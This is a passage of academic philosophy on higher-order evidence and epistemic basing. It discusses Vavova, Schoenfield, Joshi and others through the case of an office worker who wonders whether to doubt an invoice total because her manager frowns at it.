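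Vavova distinguishes an error that is merely possible from one that the evidence makes probable. The volunteer has learned that there is a 50% chance that she was primed, so she can't dismiss the email by recalling how good the data looked and thinking "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" One of the experimenters could reasonably think exactly that, because it is merely possible that somebody primed her, as it is possible that she was adopted as a baby. Vavova makes the same point with the example of a friend who says over coffee that you might be a brain in a vat. This is much less worrying than a friend confessing that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one.

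Vavova concludes from these cases that you must revise your confidence about something, so far as you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken includes being unreliable, irrational or overconfident, as well as having a false belief. She rejects the more demanding principle that you must revise to the extent that you *lack* good independent reason to think you are not mistaken.

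Her principle allows for degrees. A 30% chance of having been primed would give the volunteer some reason to worry, though less than a 70% chance would. Mara has about a 31% chance of being wrong after an informative frown, so she should worry to roughly that degree. If he frowns at everything, the frown gives her no new reason to suspect a mistake, so under the principle she need not lower her confidence any further.

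One of Vavova's examples comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford. Cohen noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between sentences true by meaning alone and sentences true because of how the world is), while Harvard graduates who knew the same arguments tended to reject it. He had picked Oxford more or less on a whim and thought the two departments equally good. Vavova thinks he should therefore be less confident in the distinction, because one of the departments seems to be misleading its students and he has no independent reason to think it is Harvard's.

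He could have dismissed the worry if he had known that Harvard's leading opponent of the distinction was very charismatic and its leading defender at Oxford was a bore, since charm would then be more likely to sway students at Harvard than at Oxford. Mara could likewise dismiss a frown if she knew that her manager frowns at any total over his budget.

The more demanding principle leads to scepticism. To show on independent grounds that she is any good at arithmetic, Mara would have to set aside all her arithmetic, and then she couldn't even count her past successes to arrive at 90%. Vavova imagines a version of Cohen whose every other belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set it aside, he would have no way to judge whether he was likely to be wrong. Vavova's own principle then doesn't require him to revise anything, while the one she rejects would penalize him for failing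 to do the impossible.

### Schoenfield's challenge

Schoenfield argues that someone trying to find out the truth has no reason to draw the line here, though it seems a sensible place. She starts with an everyday doubt. On her way to work, she hears a fictional story about a house that burned down because someone left the stove on, and she begins to worry about her own stove. Then she remembers that she cleaned it just before leaving and would have noticed if it was on, so she stops worrying.

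She has reasoned from a "perspective of doubt". A perspective is a set of commitments aimed at truth, including beliefs and rules for inferring one belief from another. A perspective of doubt leaves out some of one's usual commitments. She set aside her belief that the stove was off but kept her memory of cleaning it, and could reason her way back to it. The tired detective can't do this, because once she sets aside the night's reasoning, she has nothing to restore her confidence in Lucy's guilt. If she therefore gives up her belief, she "defers to doubt".

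But some kinds of doubt also leave people unable to reason their way back to everyday beliefs. Someone who sets aside induction (reasoning from past experience to what hasn't yet been observed) can't recover the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet hardly anyone gives up that belief as a result. Schoenfield asks what could justify deferring to doubt in the detective's case but not in this one. Steadfast philosophers, who defer in neither case, don't have to answer, and neither do sceptics, who defer in both. Nor does anyone who thinks they could argue a sceptic out of scepticism. The challenge is for people like Vavova and Christensen, who think the two cases differ.

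They answer that the detective, with her reasoning set aside, has a positive reason to suspect a mistake, while a person without induction merely lacks reasons to think that she is right. *Deferring to Doubt* doesn't dispute this difference, but denies that it can matter to someone who is deciding what to believe and cares only about accuracy. Such a person must deliberate from a perspective that either includes the disputed reasoning or doesn't.

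Suppose Mara still relies on her addition while she wonders whether to defer. She can see that someone who ignored the sum would be only 69% confident in 4,310. But Mara has the sum, so she has more evidence, and she can infer from it that this is one of the 180 challenged totals that are right. Lowering her confidence would be like deferring to someone with less evidence. That person would have good reason to suspect a mistake, but Mara seems to have an answer to that reason.

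Now suppose she has already stopped relying on the addition, so she is deliberating from the perspective of doubt. If she asks whether to be only 69% confident, the answer is obviously yes. But the same would happen if she had set aside induction and asked whether to expect the sunrise. She would have no reason to expect it and none to expect the opposite. This lack of reasons is why she would suspend judgement, so it can't also be a reason to believe the sun will rise.

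Whether deferring looks like a good idea depends entirely on whether she has already set the reasoning aside. Schoenfield concludes that neither Vavova's two principles nor anything similar could help a truth-seeker decide which doubts to defer to.

The first half of her argument assumes that Mara's full evidence doesn't already favour lower confidence. Schoenfield says this assumption is crucial and far from obvious. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* explains it with a pilot who is told in mid-air that she has hypoxia. Before take-off, she had views about how likely she was to have enough fuel given various gauge readings, and she didn't think the likelihood depended on the state of her brain during the flight. So if she updates in the standard way, she should ignore the news about her brain once she has the readings.

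Schoenfield's claim is limited to cases in which standard updating doesn't already tell you to lose confidence, so it differs from the notorious argument that if you believe something, you may dismiss all evidence against it as misleading. Suppose Mara believed the total was 4,310 only because a colleague had told her, and a second colleague denied it. Standard updating would tell her to lose confidence, because she would have thought all along that such a denial made 4,310 less likely.

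### Two objections and a robot

One might object that Mara can deliberate from a neutral position, in which she hasn't decided whether to rely on her addition. *Deferring to Doubt* answers that a perspective is just a set of commitments, which must either permit the reasoning or not. It may be indeterminate which perspective Mara occupies, but then it is also indeterminate whether she should defer, and this gives her no reason either to defer or not to.

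Another suggestion is that Vavova's principles are meant to help people recover their ordinary beliefs from a sceptical perspective. But that would require a rule permitting belief for no reason at all, which almost nobody accepts. If an urn contains black and white marbles in unknown proportions, you can't rationally believe that the next one drawn will be black just because you have no reason to expect either colour. Vavova permits belief without *independent* reasons, which presupposes that the believer has other reasons, and someone who has really given up induction has no reason to expect the sun to rise.

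*Deferring to Doubt* also rejects one of Schoenfield's own earlier proposals. The detective's perspective of doubt yields a definite 50%, whereas someone without induction might have no idea how likely the sunrise is. An attitude that vague perhaps doesn't rule out returning to the ordinary belief. Schoenfield came to think this proposal works only against some sceptics, because others argue that a person with no reason to favour either of two possibilities should give each exactly 50%.

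If truth-seekers can't find a rule that separates these doubts, it is puzzling that almost everyone treats them differently. Schoenfield explains this with the example of a robot bound for Mars. If its designer is certain that it will always respond correctly to evidence, she should program it to ignore any Martians who show it records of similar robots malfunctioning, since she knows that these would be misleading. If she instead thinks that a low battery reduces some of its calculations to chance, she should program it to discard those results when its battery is low and return to its earlier probabilities. But she won't want it to abandon everything it knows about Earth whenever it can't recover that knowledge from scratch.

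The robot will therefore defer to some doubts and not others, only because its designer trusts some of its abilities more than others. *Deferring to Doubt* predicts that the robot would fail if it looked for a theory of knowledge to justify this pattern. Schoenfield speculates that people are in a similar position. It may have helped our ancestors to worry about slips of reasoning but not about whether there was an external world. She warns that this account of the past doesn't justify the pattern, because accepting it requires already trusting induction and the senses.

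She also suggests a psychological explanation. People have learned to live with the fact that they can't recover their beliefs if they step back far enough. But they can normally recover a belief after a small step back, by remembering that they are generally reliable. Evidence that they have lost sleep prevents this, and the resulting discomfort can lead them to give up the belief.

*Deferring to Doubt* ends with a radically permissive view, on which one may keep or abandon a belief in response to evidence like Alex's, and may even be a sceptic or not. Deference to doubt "simply happens to us". If so, there is no better, truth-directed reason for deferring or not deferring that Mara's wish for approval could override.

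Even so, if she sets aside only this sum, she should still be 69% confident in the total, or 90% if the manager frowns at everything. To have no opinion about the total, she would have to set aside her arithmetic in general, and then she would have to give up yesterday's totals too. It is hard to find a perspective of doubt from which she should drop this one total and keep the others.

### What defenders can reply

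*Deferring to Doubt* leaves open that Vavova's principles might be true of rationality even if they can't guide a truth-seeker's deliberation. A defender could make only this weaker claim. A man who is convinced that his doctor lies to him will see no reason to listen to her, but it doesn't follow that ignoring her is rational. Schoenfield is suspicious of any principle of rationality that wouldn't appeal to a truth-seeker, because she thinks rationality matters only as a means to truth, though she recognizes that others may disagree.

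Vavova argues that the line she draws is not arbitrary, because something counts as evidence of error only against a background of beliefs that one takes for granted. The detective can set aside one night's work and still have plenty of beliefs from which to judge how likely she is to be wrong, but somebody who sets aside everything can't judge anything. This explains well why only the detective can follow Vavova's advice. Schoenfield could still ask why the detective should want to follow it while the fingerprints seem to her to point so clearly to Lucy.

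A defender could also question whether Mara, until she sets her addition aside, must be free to use it as evidence of its own correctness. Perspectives contain rules as well as beliefs, and hers might include a rule against such use when independent signs suggest an error. Then she would have reason to lower her confidence before abandoning the sum. But on Schoenfield's definition, a truth-directed perspective forbids any step that looks likely to reduce accuracy, and doubting 4,310 looks like such a step as long as Mara trusts the sum.

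The best reply may be to consider Mara before she opens the envelope, when she has no sum to trust or distrust. She then stands to her later self much as the designer stands to the robot, and can ask which policy for handling frowns would make her confidence most accurate over the next thousand sums. One standard measure of inaccuracy squares the distance between a person's confidence and the truth, so the penalty for being certain is zero if the answer is right and one point if it is wrong. If she stays certain of all 260 challenged totals, her penalty will be 80 points, compared with about 55 if she is 69% confident in each.

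She would do better still by remaining certain of the right totals and doubting the wrong ones, but she has no way to do that. This way of thinking also separates the doubts as Vavova wanted, since Mara has good reason to plan for frowns and sleepless nights but none to plan for the failure of induction, on which all her estimates rely. It wouldn't persuade a sceptic, but it can still help someone who isn't one.

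A steadfast philosopher can accept all of this and still say that Mara has found a prudent policy, not a rational belief, as Tal says of Watson and his hunches. And if Mara still trusts her sum when the frown comes, she may see no point in keeping to the plan. So the defender must hold that, for people who make mistakes they can't detect, the rational degree of confidence is whatever the best usable policy would give them. That seems plausible for sums in an office, where there is a record to go by, but it is harder to apply to most political or philosophical opinions, where nobody has kept one.

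*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* points towards a way to make the view fit standard updating. It argues that one can't coherently treat judgement as an instrument if the doubt is about what rationality requires. But the detective's doubt may not be of that kind. She may only be unsure whether her late-night judgement is reliable, as she might be about a thermometer. The calculation for Mara treats her judgement in this way. It uses how often a number is right when she has written it down and her manager has frowned at it, not what the invoices make it rational to believe. It would therefore give the same 69% whether Mara had worked out the odds or had lost just that much confidence because she couldn't bear to see him frown.

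## The view that a belief changed in order to please is irrational

Many people would still call Mara irrational if she had revised her confidence only because she disliked the frown. They are judging the reason for her confidence, not how high it is.

This matters most when Mara's evidence favours giving way. Suppose her manager is a much better judge of totals than he has been so far, and challenges 80% of wrong totals but only 4% of right ones. When he asks "Are you sure?", her chance of being right falls from 90% to 31%. A steadfast philosopher would say that she should still rely on her addition. Everyone else should agree that she now has good reason to stop believing 4,310, at least until she adds up the column again.

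Suppose that Mara knows how good he is at this but doesn't think about it, and abandons her total only because she wants him to be pleased with her. Her doubt is supported, because his challenge is good evidence of error. But it is not well-founded, because it rests on the prospect of his approval, which is no sign that she added badly. Her change of mind is therefore neither unsupported yielding nor warranted updating. If he frowned at everything, her doubt would be neither supported nor well-founded.

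The charge of irrationality fails if the wish for approval only leads her to recheck the figures. Suppose she adds up the column again, makes a mistake and gets 4,370. On the earlier assumptions about her second attempts, a new total that differs from a challenged one is right about 86% of the time. This gives her a strong reason to switch, and if she switches for that reason, her new belief is well-founded, though false. If she gets 4,310 again, dropping that total to please him would go against her evidence.

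Kelly has defended motivated reasoners on similar grounds. According to Yim's *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, Kelly thinks that a person whose wishes have skewed the evidence he collects may still respond properly to all the evidence he ends up with. Yim objects that he may have responded irrationally while he was still collecting it. Both claims can be true, because a person can search badly and then draw the right conclusion from what he finds.

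Some philosophers reject the assumption that a justified belief must be based on what supports it. Silva (2014), in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, argues that there is virtually no reason to accept it, although he agrees that *knowledge* requires a proper basis. If he is right, Mara's doubt might be justified whatever her motive. But this is a minority position, and Silva himself suggests in *Response to Oliveira on Doxastic Justification and the Basing Relation* (2019) that there may be a way to defend the usual view.

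### Would she have doubted a stranger?

We can stipulate what moved Mara, but in real life a person's motive is hard to find out. One could ask whether she would have revised her total if the frown had come from someone whose approval she didn't want, such as an outside auditor she will never see again who is exactly as good as her manager at spotting wrong totals. If she would have ignored the auditor, she seems to have given way because she wanted to please her manager. One could also ask what she would have done if she still wanted her manager's approval but knew that he frowned at random, so that his frown was no evidence of an error. If she would still have given way, his skill at spotting errors seems to have played no part.

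These questions fit what Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, calls the dispositional account. Roughly, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when she loses the reason. The comparison is fair only if the sole difference between the manager and the auditor is that Mara wants to please the manager. This is hard to arrange outside a thought experiment, because people often want the approval of those who know more than they do. For example, a student who gives way to her teacher but not to a passer-by may just be a good judge of who knows the subject.

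The test can also go wrong because of attention. Perhaps Mara would have held firm with the auditor only because she wouldn't have been watching his face. With her manager, the wish makes her notice the frown, and she then thinks about how often he is right. Her doubt depends on the wish without resting on it. McCain's (2012) account of basing handles this case well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a belief rests only on its direct causes, which are roughly those that make a difference even when one sets aside everything else that affects the belief. The question is then whether removing the wish would change anything once Mara has noticed the frown and considered her manager's record. If not, the wish is not part of her basis for doubting.

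Mixed motives are harder to judge. Suppose her doubt depends on both the evidence and the wish to please, and neither would have been enough by itself. She would have held firm against the auditor, and also against a manager who frowned at random. McCain adds the condition that the reasons on which a belief rests must be enough to sustain it without its other direct causes. Her manager's record fails that condition, so her doubt doesn't rest on the record alone.

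That view seems harsh if the wish to please caused only a small, final part of the change. It may be better to criticize her by degree. If his record would have brought her confidence down to 31% and the wish took it down to 10%, one could criticize her only for the last 21 points. But this works only if the two influences add up, and people's confidence rarely divides so neatly.

The test fails when either cause would have been enough alone. Mara would have revised for the auditor, which suggests that her wish to please made no difference, and for the manager who frowns at random, which suggests that the evidence made no difference either. Together, these results imply that her doubt rests on nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such cases to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle one would hold it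 up alone. If two good reasons each cause a belief in the normal way, and either would have been enough, the belief rests on both.

If the same applies to a good reason and a wish, Mara's doubt rests on her manager's record as well as on her wish. It seems fair to call it well-founded on this occasion. She still has a bad habit, because she would also have given way to a frown that gave her no reason to doubt, but that doesn't mean she formed this doubt badly.

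The record might also have changed her mind if the wish hadn't done so first. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be based on a reason that would have produced it if something else hadn't. Much of this debate concerns Keith Lehrer's story about a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has apparently committed seven murders, and everyone blames the client for an eighth. The lawyer reads in the cards that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, and believes it. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the same thing. He sees that the proof is good, but he badly wants to think that the killer of all eight victims has been caught, and only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome that desire. Lehrer thinks the proof could still give him knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth murder.

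Marshall Swain tried to accommodate this verdict. Very roughly, he held that a belief can rest on a reason that didn't cause it, provided that the reason would have caused it if the actual cause had been absent and the person had still held the belief. By this standard, Mara's doubt might rest on her manager's record even if only the wish caused it. Alvin Goldman replied that if the lawyer believes only because of the cards, his belief isn't justified. Goldman's answer seems better for Mara too, because she didn't use the record, even though it is to her credit that she would have.

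### Whether suspending judgement needs a basis

People can have reasons for suspending judgement as well as for believing, so Mara may be open to criticism even though she ends up with no total. In *Epistemic Reasons II*, for example, Edna suspends judgement on string theory because it makes too few falsifiable predictions. Bobby, by contrast, believes that he will see an old friend again because a fortune cookie told him so. Both have reasons for their attitudes. Jessie, however, has some groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion, which explains why she has them but isn't her reason for having them.

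Losing a belief doesn't always require a reason. If Mara forgot the total over lunch, nobody would ask what her forgetting was based on. The frown might have a similar effect if it rattled her so much that she forgot the number. She would then be more like Jessie than Edna, and it would be a mistake to accuse her of changing her mind to please someone. In the original story, though, she hesitates over the total and then decides not to believe it. Tal treats suspending judgement as an attitude that can fit or fail to fit the evidence, and it seems that such an attitude could also have a good or bad basis.

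A lack of evidence is normally reason enough to have no opinion, as most people have none about whether the number of invoices issued in France last year was odd or even. But Mara already had good evidence for 4,310. To suspend judgement rationally, she needs something that weakens or outweighs that evidence, and she must do so because of it.

### Taking good evidence seriously for a bad reason

So far, Mara has not treated her manager's frown as evidence about her accuracy. In real life, her wish for his approval might lead her to do so, by making her think "He'd know". Her doubt would then rest on a good reason, since he is good at spotting errors, but she would treat it as a reason only because she wanted his approval.

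Carter and McKenna argue in *Skepticism Motivated* that basing a belief on good evidence is not enough to make it well-founded. In one of their cases, Rae irrationally believes that only French cartographers are reliable. She finds three pieces of evidence for a claim about a map in the work of an Italian, Giacomo Gastaldi, and disregards them. Later she finds the same evidence in the work of a Frenchman, Pierre Desceliers, and accepts the claim on that basis. Her belief rests on good evidence, but she accepts that evidence only because Desceliers is French, so Carter and McKenna conclude that the belief is not well-founded. Turri's juror who relied on tea leaves made much the same mistake.

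They use Rae to assess beliefs shaped by political loyalty. Tim tends to trust whatever opinions the people around him approve of, and he grows up in a family that praises sound climate science. He believes, correctly and with excellent evidence, that human activity is warming the planet. But if he accepts that evidence only because it is socially approved, his belief has the same defect as Rae's. A second student with the same habits grows up in a family that scorns climate science and comes to deny that temperatures are rising.

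One might reply that Tim is sensibly deferring to recognized authorities. Carter and McKenna agree that there is nothing wrong with deferring to people because they are likely to be right. They object to deferring to people because those people share one's values, and they cite survey results from Dan Kahan and colleagues to show how badly this can work. Of respondents on the American left, 78% thought most scientists agree that global temperatures are rising, compared with 19% on the right. But 37% on the right thought most scientists agree that nuclear waste can be buried safely, compared with 20% on the left. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences have found a scientific consensus on both points. So someone who trusted the left would have done better on the climate, but worse on nuclear waste, than someone who trusted the right.

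Another reply is that a belief only needs to rest on good reasons, and Tim's does. Carter and McKenna answer that this is not enough on any of the main theories of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason. Some philosophers think that a belief rests on a reason if the person thinks it is a good reason, but she might think so out of prejudice or wishful thinking. Others say that she must infer the belief from the reason, or that the reason must cause the belief. But people can make inferences incompetently, and a reason can cause a belief through a generally unreliable habit. Rae's habit is unreliable even if every French cartographer she reads happens to be accurate, just as guessing is unreliable in general even if somebody has arranged for a particular guess to be right.

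Much of this applies to a wish to conform. Tim is already something of a conformist, and Carter and McKenna mention in a note that a fuller description of him would include desires such as wanting to fit in. Mara defers sensibly if she trusts her manager's frown because he is good at spotting errors. But if she would trust the frown of any boss she wanted to please, her habit is unreliable, even though this boss happens to be a good judge.

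But whether someone is like Rae depends on what she would have done with the same evidence from another source. Rae ignored the Italian, so Mara is like her only if she would have ignored an equally skilled auditor. Mixed motives are therefore a problem for this argument, as they are for the test with the auditor. Rae also accepts the evidence *only* because its author is French. If his nationality had merely persuaded her to open his book, and she had then judged the evidence on its merits, she would resemble Mara after the wish led her back to the figures.

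Carter and McKenna also describe Diane, who grows up in a family like Tim's but accepts the evidence because it strikes her as good. Then she reads the psychological research on politically motivated reasoning and learns that introspection is a poor guide to what shapes one's beliefs. She comes to think it very possible that she, too, holds her belief because it suits her political and cultural outlook. On some theories of defeat, such as Michael Bergmann's, she could lose her justification if she takes this possibility to undermine her belief, even though her belief isn't in fact politically motivated.

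They present these as worries, not settled results, and admit that their cases are much simpler than the causes of most people's political beliefs. Their conclusion about Rae is the most convincing part of the argument. It shows that having and using good evidence may not be enough to make a belief rational if one would have dismissed the same evidence from someone less agreeable.

### Whether a social reason can be a good one

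The argument from basis assumes that the approval of Mara's manager is not a good reason for her to change her mind. Some philosophers would question this, and their best cases involve friendship. Rioux's *On the Epistemic Costs of Friendship* discusses one such case. A colleague tells Emma that her friend Laura knowingly broke a man's heart by ignoring his calls after sleeping with him. A stranger would probably believe the story, but Emma looks for an innocent explanation and suspends judgement, as a loyal friend might.

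Sarah Stroud imagines a historian who has the same evidence about a person's good character as that person's friends. It seems that the historian might still believe an accusation sooner than they would, so the difference between Emma and a stranger may not be only that Emma knows Laura better. Stroud and Simon Keller think friends should act rather like defence lawyers, but sincerely. A friend who defends you in public while privately believing the worst isn't on your side. So being a good friend seems to depend on what a person believes as well as on what she says.

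Some philosophers have tried to show that Emma is responding rationally to her evidence. They think that how much evidence a person needs can depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Claire, who has a severe peanut allergy, needs better evidence that a cake is free of nuts than her friend does. Emma might likewise need strong evidence before believing something that could wreck her friendship if it were false.

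Rioux replies that the two cases differ because Claire's belief that the cake is safe will harm her only if it is false, whereas Emma fails Laura as soon as she believes the accusation, even if it is true. Rioux compares Emma to a programmer who reads that conditions are bad at a company where she is about to have an interview. If the programmer believes the article, she will have to go on looking for work, whether or not it is true. If that makes her more reluctant to believe it, she is engaged in wishful thinking. Rioux concludes that Emma's bias makes her a better friend but less rational, though even a loyal friend should accept decisive proof.

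This distinction helps with Mara's case. If a wrong total would cost a supplier a lot of money, perhaps she needs more evidence than usual before she settles on 4,310. But sticking to the total would displease her manager even if it is right, so a higher standard of evidence doesn't excuse doubting it to please him. If friendship sometimes requires irrational beliefs, one can admire Emma's loyalty without calling her doubt rational, and the same would be true of Mara.

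Pragmatists about belief, such as Susanna Rinard, go further and argue that practical considerations can be good reasons for believing something. Rinard applies this view to cases like Emma's. If it is correct, Mara's wish for approval can't be ruled out as a reason to revise her judgement just because it has no bearing on the invoices.

The usual objection is that the wish to please is the wrong kind of reason. It may make it good for Mara to doubt the total, but it isn't evidence that the total is wrong. If someone offered her £1,000 to believe that the total was 9,000, she would have a reason to *get herself* to believe it, perhaps through hypnosis. But the money wouldn't help her work out what the invoices add up to, and most people couldn't believe the figure just by thinking of the reward.

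A pragmatist can answer that this shows only how hard it is to believe at will. People can't fall asleep at will either, but they often have good reason to sleep. The pragmatist can also say that evidence doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. Almost nobody thinks that one should believe everything that is 51% likely, or only what is certain, so something else must help to set the standard. This is a good point, but it does little to defend Mara, who raises the standard for 4,310 because her manager dislikes that total, instead of setting one in advance for all totals.

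Pragmatists could still say that doubting the total was the best thing for Mara to do overall, but that is hard to believe because her manager has no obvious interest in her private opinions. She could please him by saying "maybe not" while continuing to believe 4,310. Emma can't satisfy Laura by pretending if true friendship requires sincerity. So even if social reasons can justify some beliefs, Mara needs to show that she gained something by actually doubting, and there is no such gain in the story.

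### Pride and self-trust

If a wish for approval is a bad reason to doubt a judgement, pride is an equally bad reason not to. Suppose one of Mara's colleagues also has a 31% chance of being right after the same manager frowns, but keeps her total because she hates being corrected. Most people would find her less servile than Mara, but neither her dislike of correction nor Mara's wish for approval is evidence of whether their totals are right.

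The colleague's case is less clear if the manager frowns at everything. Her evidence then favours keeping the total, and she may still believe it because of her addition. Her pride might only have stopped an uninformative frown from scaring her out of it. Similarly, if she wore earplugs while doing a sum in a noisy office, they would help to explain why she still believes her answer, but they wouldn't be her reason for believing it. If her pride would also have made her ignore an informative challenge, she is open to criticism, but once again for her habits. Her belief in the total could still be well-founded.

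Self-trust is a more respectable motive than pride. One might think it valuable in itself for people to stand by their own judgement, especially on matters they have thought about for years. A person who suspended judgement on every question that divides intelligent people might have few convictions left, and she would have to set aside arguments that still seemed good to her. Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, describes one kind of self-trust as optimism about the reliability of one's belief-forming practices. He argues that this optimism is in tension with principles that require people to revise their beliefs when others disagree, because people who follow those principles must stop relying on the practices that led to the disputed belief.

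This may explain why giving way can feel like a loss even when it is sensible, but it doesn't follow that Mara should hold firm. *Epistemic Self-Trust and Doxastic Disagreements* argues that trust in one's own faculties is no reason to hold firm when others disagree. If Mara's self-trust is confidence in her record, it is well placed, since she gets 90% of her sums right. But the calculation that led to 31% already includes that record, so she can't count it again in favour of 4,310.

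If self-trust means that Mara wants to be someone who stands by her own judgement, it might be a good reason for her to speak up in meetings, or to ask her manager what he thinks is wrong with the total. But it has no more bearing on what the invoices add up to than his approval does. Long-held moral or political convictions may be different, because part of their value may lie in understanding them for oneself, but it would be odd to feel that way about the March invoices. Anyone who thinks Mara may keep her total for the sake of self-trust will find it hard to explain why she may not drop it to get on with her manager.

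## The view that the motive is evidence about the doubt

If Mara notices her wish for approval, she may learn something about her doubt from it, though nothing about the invoices. She might think, "I'm only doubting this because he frowned and I want him to like me", and take the doubt less seriously.

People more often say this about beliefs than about doubts, as in "You only believe that because your parents do". John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that the causes which make someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Philosophers call such a challenge a debunking argument, which explains where a belief came from without offering evidence that it is false. Mara could debunk her doubt in the same way, because if she had written down 4,370, the same frown would have made her doubt that instead.

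On this view the motive is information, so it matters only to someone who knows about it. A colleague who knows how much Mara wants to please her manager could use it too, and would be less worried by her hesitation than by the hesitation of someone who didn't care what the manager thought.

### When an explanation undermines

Pointing out that a doubt has a cause can't be enough to discredit it, since all doubts and beliefs have causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts with his belief that a friend's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps to cause the belief, but it is also his grounds for it, so nobody would think less of the belief after hearing the explanation.

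A belief's cause may not be a ground for it, yet still give no reason to doubt it. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines that you are waiting for a friend in a café that sells used books. The friend is late, so you pick up a history of the Middle Ages and learn about the economy of some fourteenth-century city. You have these beliefs only because your friend was late, but that is no reason to doubt them if the book is reliable.

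"I only doubt it because he frowned" could describe either kind of case. If Mara's manager is good at spotting errors, his frown both helps to cause her doubt and is a reason for it, like the name Owen. If the frown leads her to recheck the column and she finds a missing invoice, it is like the friend's lateness. The explanation counts against her doubt only if the frown makes her doubt the total whether or not anything is wrong. White argues that people don't generally have to lose confidence when they learn about such influences on their beliefs, and anyone who disagrees has to say what makes an influence a bad one.

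Joshi borrows White's distinction between two ways in which explaining a belief can debunk it. Sometimes learning the explanation takes away a justification you had, as when Mara learns that the office scanner confuses ones with sevens. In other cases, the way you formed the belief prevented it from ever being justified, whether or not you find out. White calls this a "blocking" debunker, and Joshi thinks it is what happens when people believe things for the social rewards. If so, reading about the psychology of conformity shows them that those beliefs were never justified.

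If Mara doubted the total to please her manager, philosophers who care about the basis of a belief would say her doubt was never well-founded. But she might also have felt uneasy and taken the unease as a sign that she had made a mistake, as it often is. That would have been reasonable until she realized where the unease came from.

### What a feeling of doubt is worth

Suppose that when nobody is watching, Mara has second thoughts about 50% of her wrong totals and 5% of her right ones. Out of 1,000 sums, of which 900 are right, she will have second thoughts about 45 right totals and 50 wrong ones. So when she has second thoughts about a total, she should be only about 47% confident in it, and she ought to check it.

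Now suppose her manager frowns at everything, and when he frowns she has second thoughts about 80% of her totals, whether they are right or wrong. She will doubt 720 right totals and 80 wrong ones, so a total she doubts is still 90% likely to be right. Her doubt may feel exactly the same as it does on a quiet afternoon, but it is no longer a sign of error. If she doesn't know what is causing it, she may lower her confidence to 47% when it should have stayed at 90%.

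The wish may make Mara's doubt weaker evidence of an error without making it worthless. If the frown leads her to doubt 60% of right totals and 80% of wrong ones, her doubt should lower her confidence in the total to about 87%. These calculations use the same formula as the ones about her manager's frown, but treat Mara's own doubt as the evidence.

If the frown is informative, noticing the wish can also stop her from counting the same evidence twice. If her manager challenges 80% of wrong totals and 20% of right ones, his frown should lower her confidence in the total to 69%. If the frown would then make her uneasy whether or not the total is right, her unease is not further evidence, and she should stay at 69%. But if she treats the unease as an independent sign of error, as it would be on a quiet afternoon, she will count the frown twice and end up at about 18%.

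Debunking a doubt removes one apparent reason for it and leaves the person with the rest of her evidence, so it doesn't restore certainty and may not restore her earlier confidence. If Mara dismissed her manager's frown because she discovered that she minded it out of a wish for approval, she would be making a new mistake, since that wish doesn't make him any worse at spotting errors.

Mara may also be wrong about her motive. Joshi cites psychological research on the "bias blind spot", the tendency to miss one's own biases, which even highly intelligent people have. Someone who hates being corrected might also be too quick to put her doubts down to a wish to please, because that lets her ignore them. Mara should therefore be unsure about her motive too. Suppose her manager frowns at everything, and she thinks it 75% likely that her unease comes from wanting to please him and 25% likely that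 it is the ordinary kind. Then her confidence should be three quarters of the way from 47% to 90%, or about 79%.

### Beliefs that bring social rewards

Joshi himself is concerned with what he calls creedal beliefs, the moral, political, religious and ideological beliefs that hold a group together. He argues that people should be less confident in a belief to the extent that being wrong about it does the individual almost no harm, other people care a great deal whether she holds it, and the evidence is too complicated for anyone to check easily.

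His main example is Susan, who thinks climate change is bunk. Bad climate policy could be terrible for everyone, including her, but her single vote will almost certainly change nothing, so her own mistake does her almost no harm. Disagreeing with her friends and neighbours might harm her a lot. Because the evidence is complicated, she can always find something that seems to support their view. Without her deciding to believe what suits her, the rewards of agreeing with them affect what she reads, what she remembers and how hard she looks for flaws. The conclusion then seems to her to be simply what the evidence shows.

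Joshi argues that Susan could not easily just pretend, because people are fairly good at spotting insincerity, and keeping up a pretence is uncomfortable and takes constant attention. The easiest way to convince others that you believe something is to believe it. Mara could say "maybe not" while privately sticking to 4,310, but real doubt might do more for her if she works with her manager every day and he can read her face.

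Joshi supports his account of how people reason with several experiments. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that even people who are good with numbers make mistakes with statistics when the data conflict with their politics. In another study, people overestimated how good those who shared their politics were at a shape-recognition task, although they stood to gain by judging accurately. These experiments are evidence that the process that produces political beliefs is influenced by something besides the facts, but they don't show that any particular belief is false or unsupported. Joshi claims only that this influence debunks such beliefs at least partly.

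The argument may seem to apply to too many beliefs. Anyone who said that aliens built the pyramids would be thought odd, few people can check the claim, and being wrong would do them little harm. Yet none of this should make anyone less confident that humans built the pyramids. Joshi answers that a mistake like this would suggest wider problems with a person's reasoning, which would be harmful, and that no group treats the question as a test of loyalty. He adds that scholars of the pyramids aren't under social pressure to reach a particular answer, so the rest of us can rely on them. The last reply seems the strongest, because it explains why a belief may be safe even if some people hold it to fit in.

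Mara's total doesn't meet Joshi's conditions either. Her manager cares about it, but anyone with the invoices can check it in a few minutes, and she might get into trouble if it is wrong. However, the conditions are meant to help people who can't see their own motives. Joshi compares them to a rule that pilots like Aisha shouldn't trust their judgement above a certain altitude. Mara doesn't need such a rule if she has already noticed why she is doubting. Joshi also says most people couldn't believe that 2 + 2 = 5 even for a billion dollars, but it is probably easier to make someone wonder whether she added a column correctly than to make her believe a particular wrong total.

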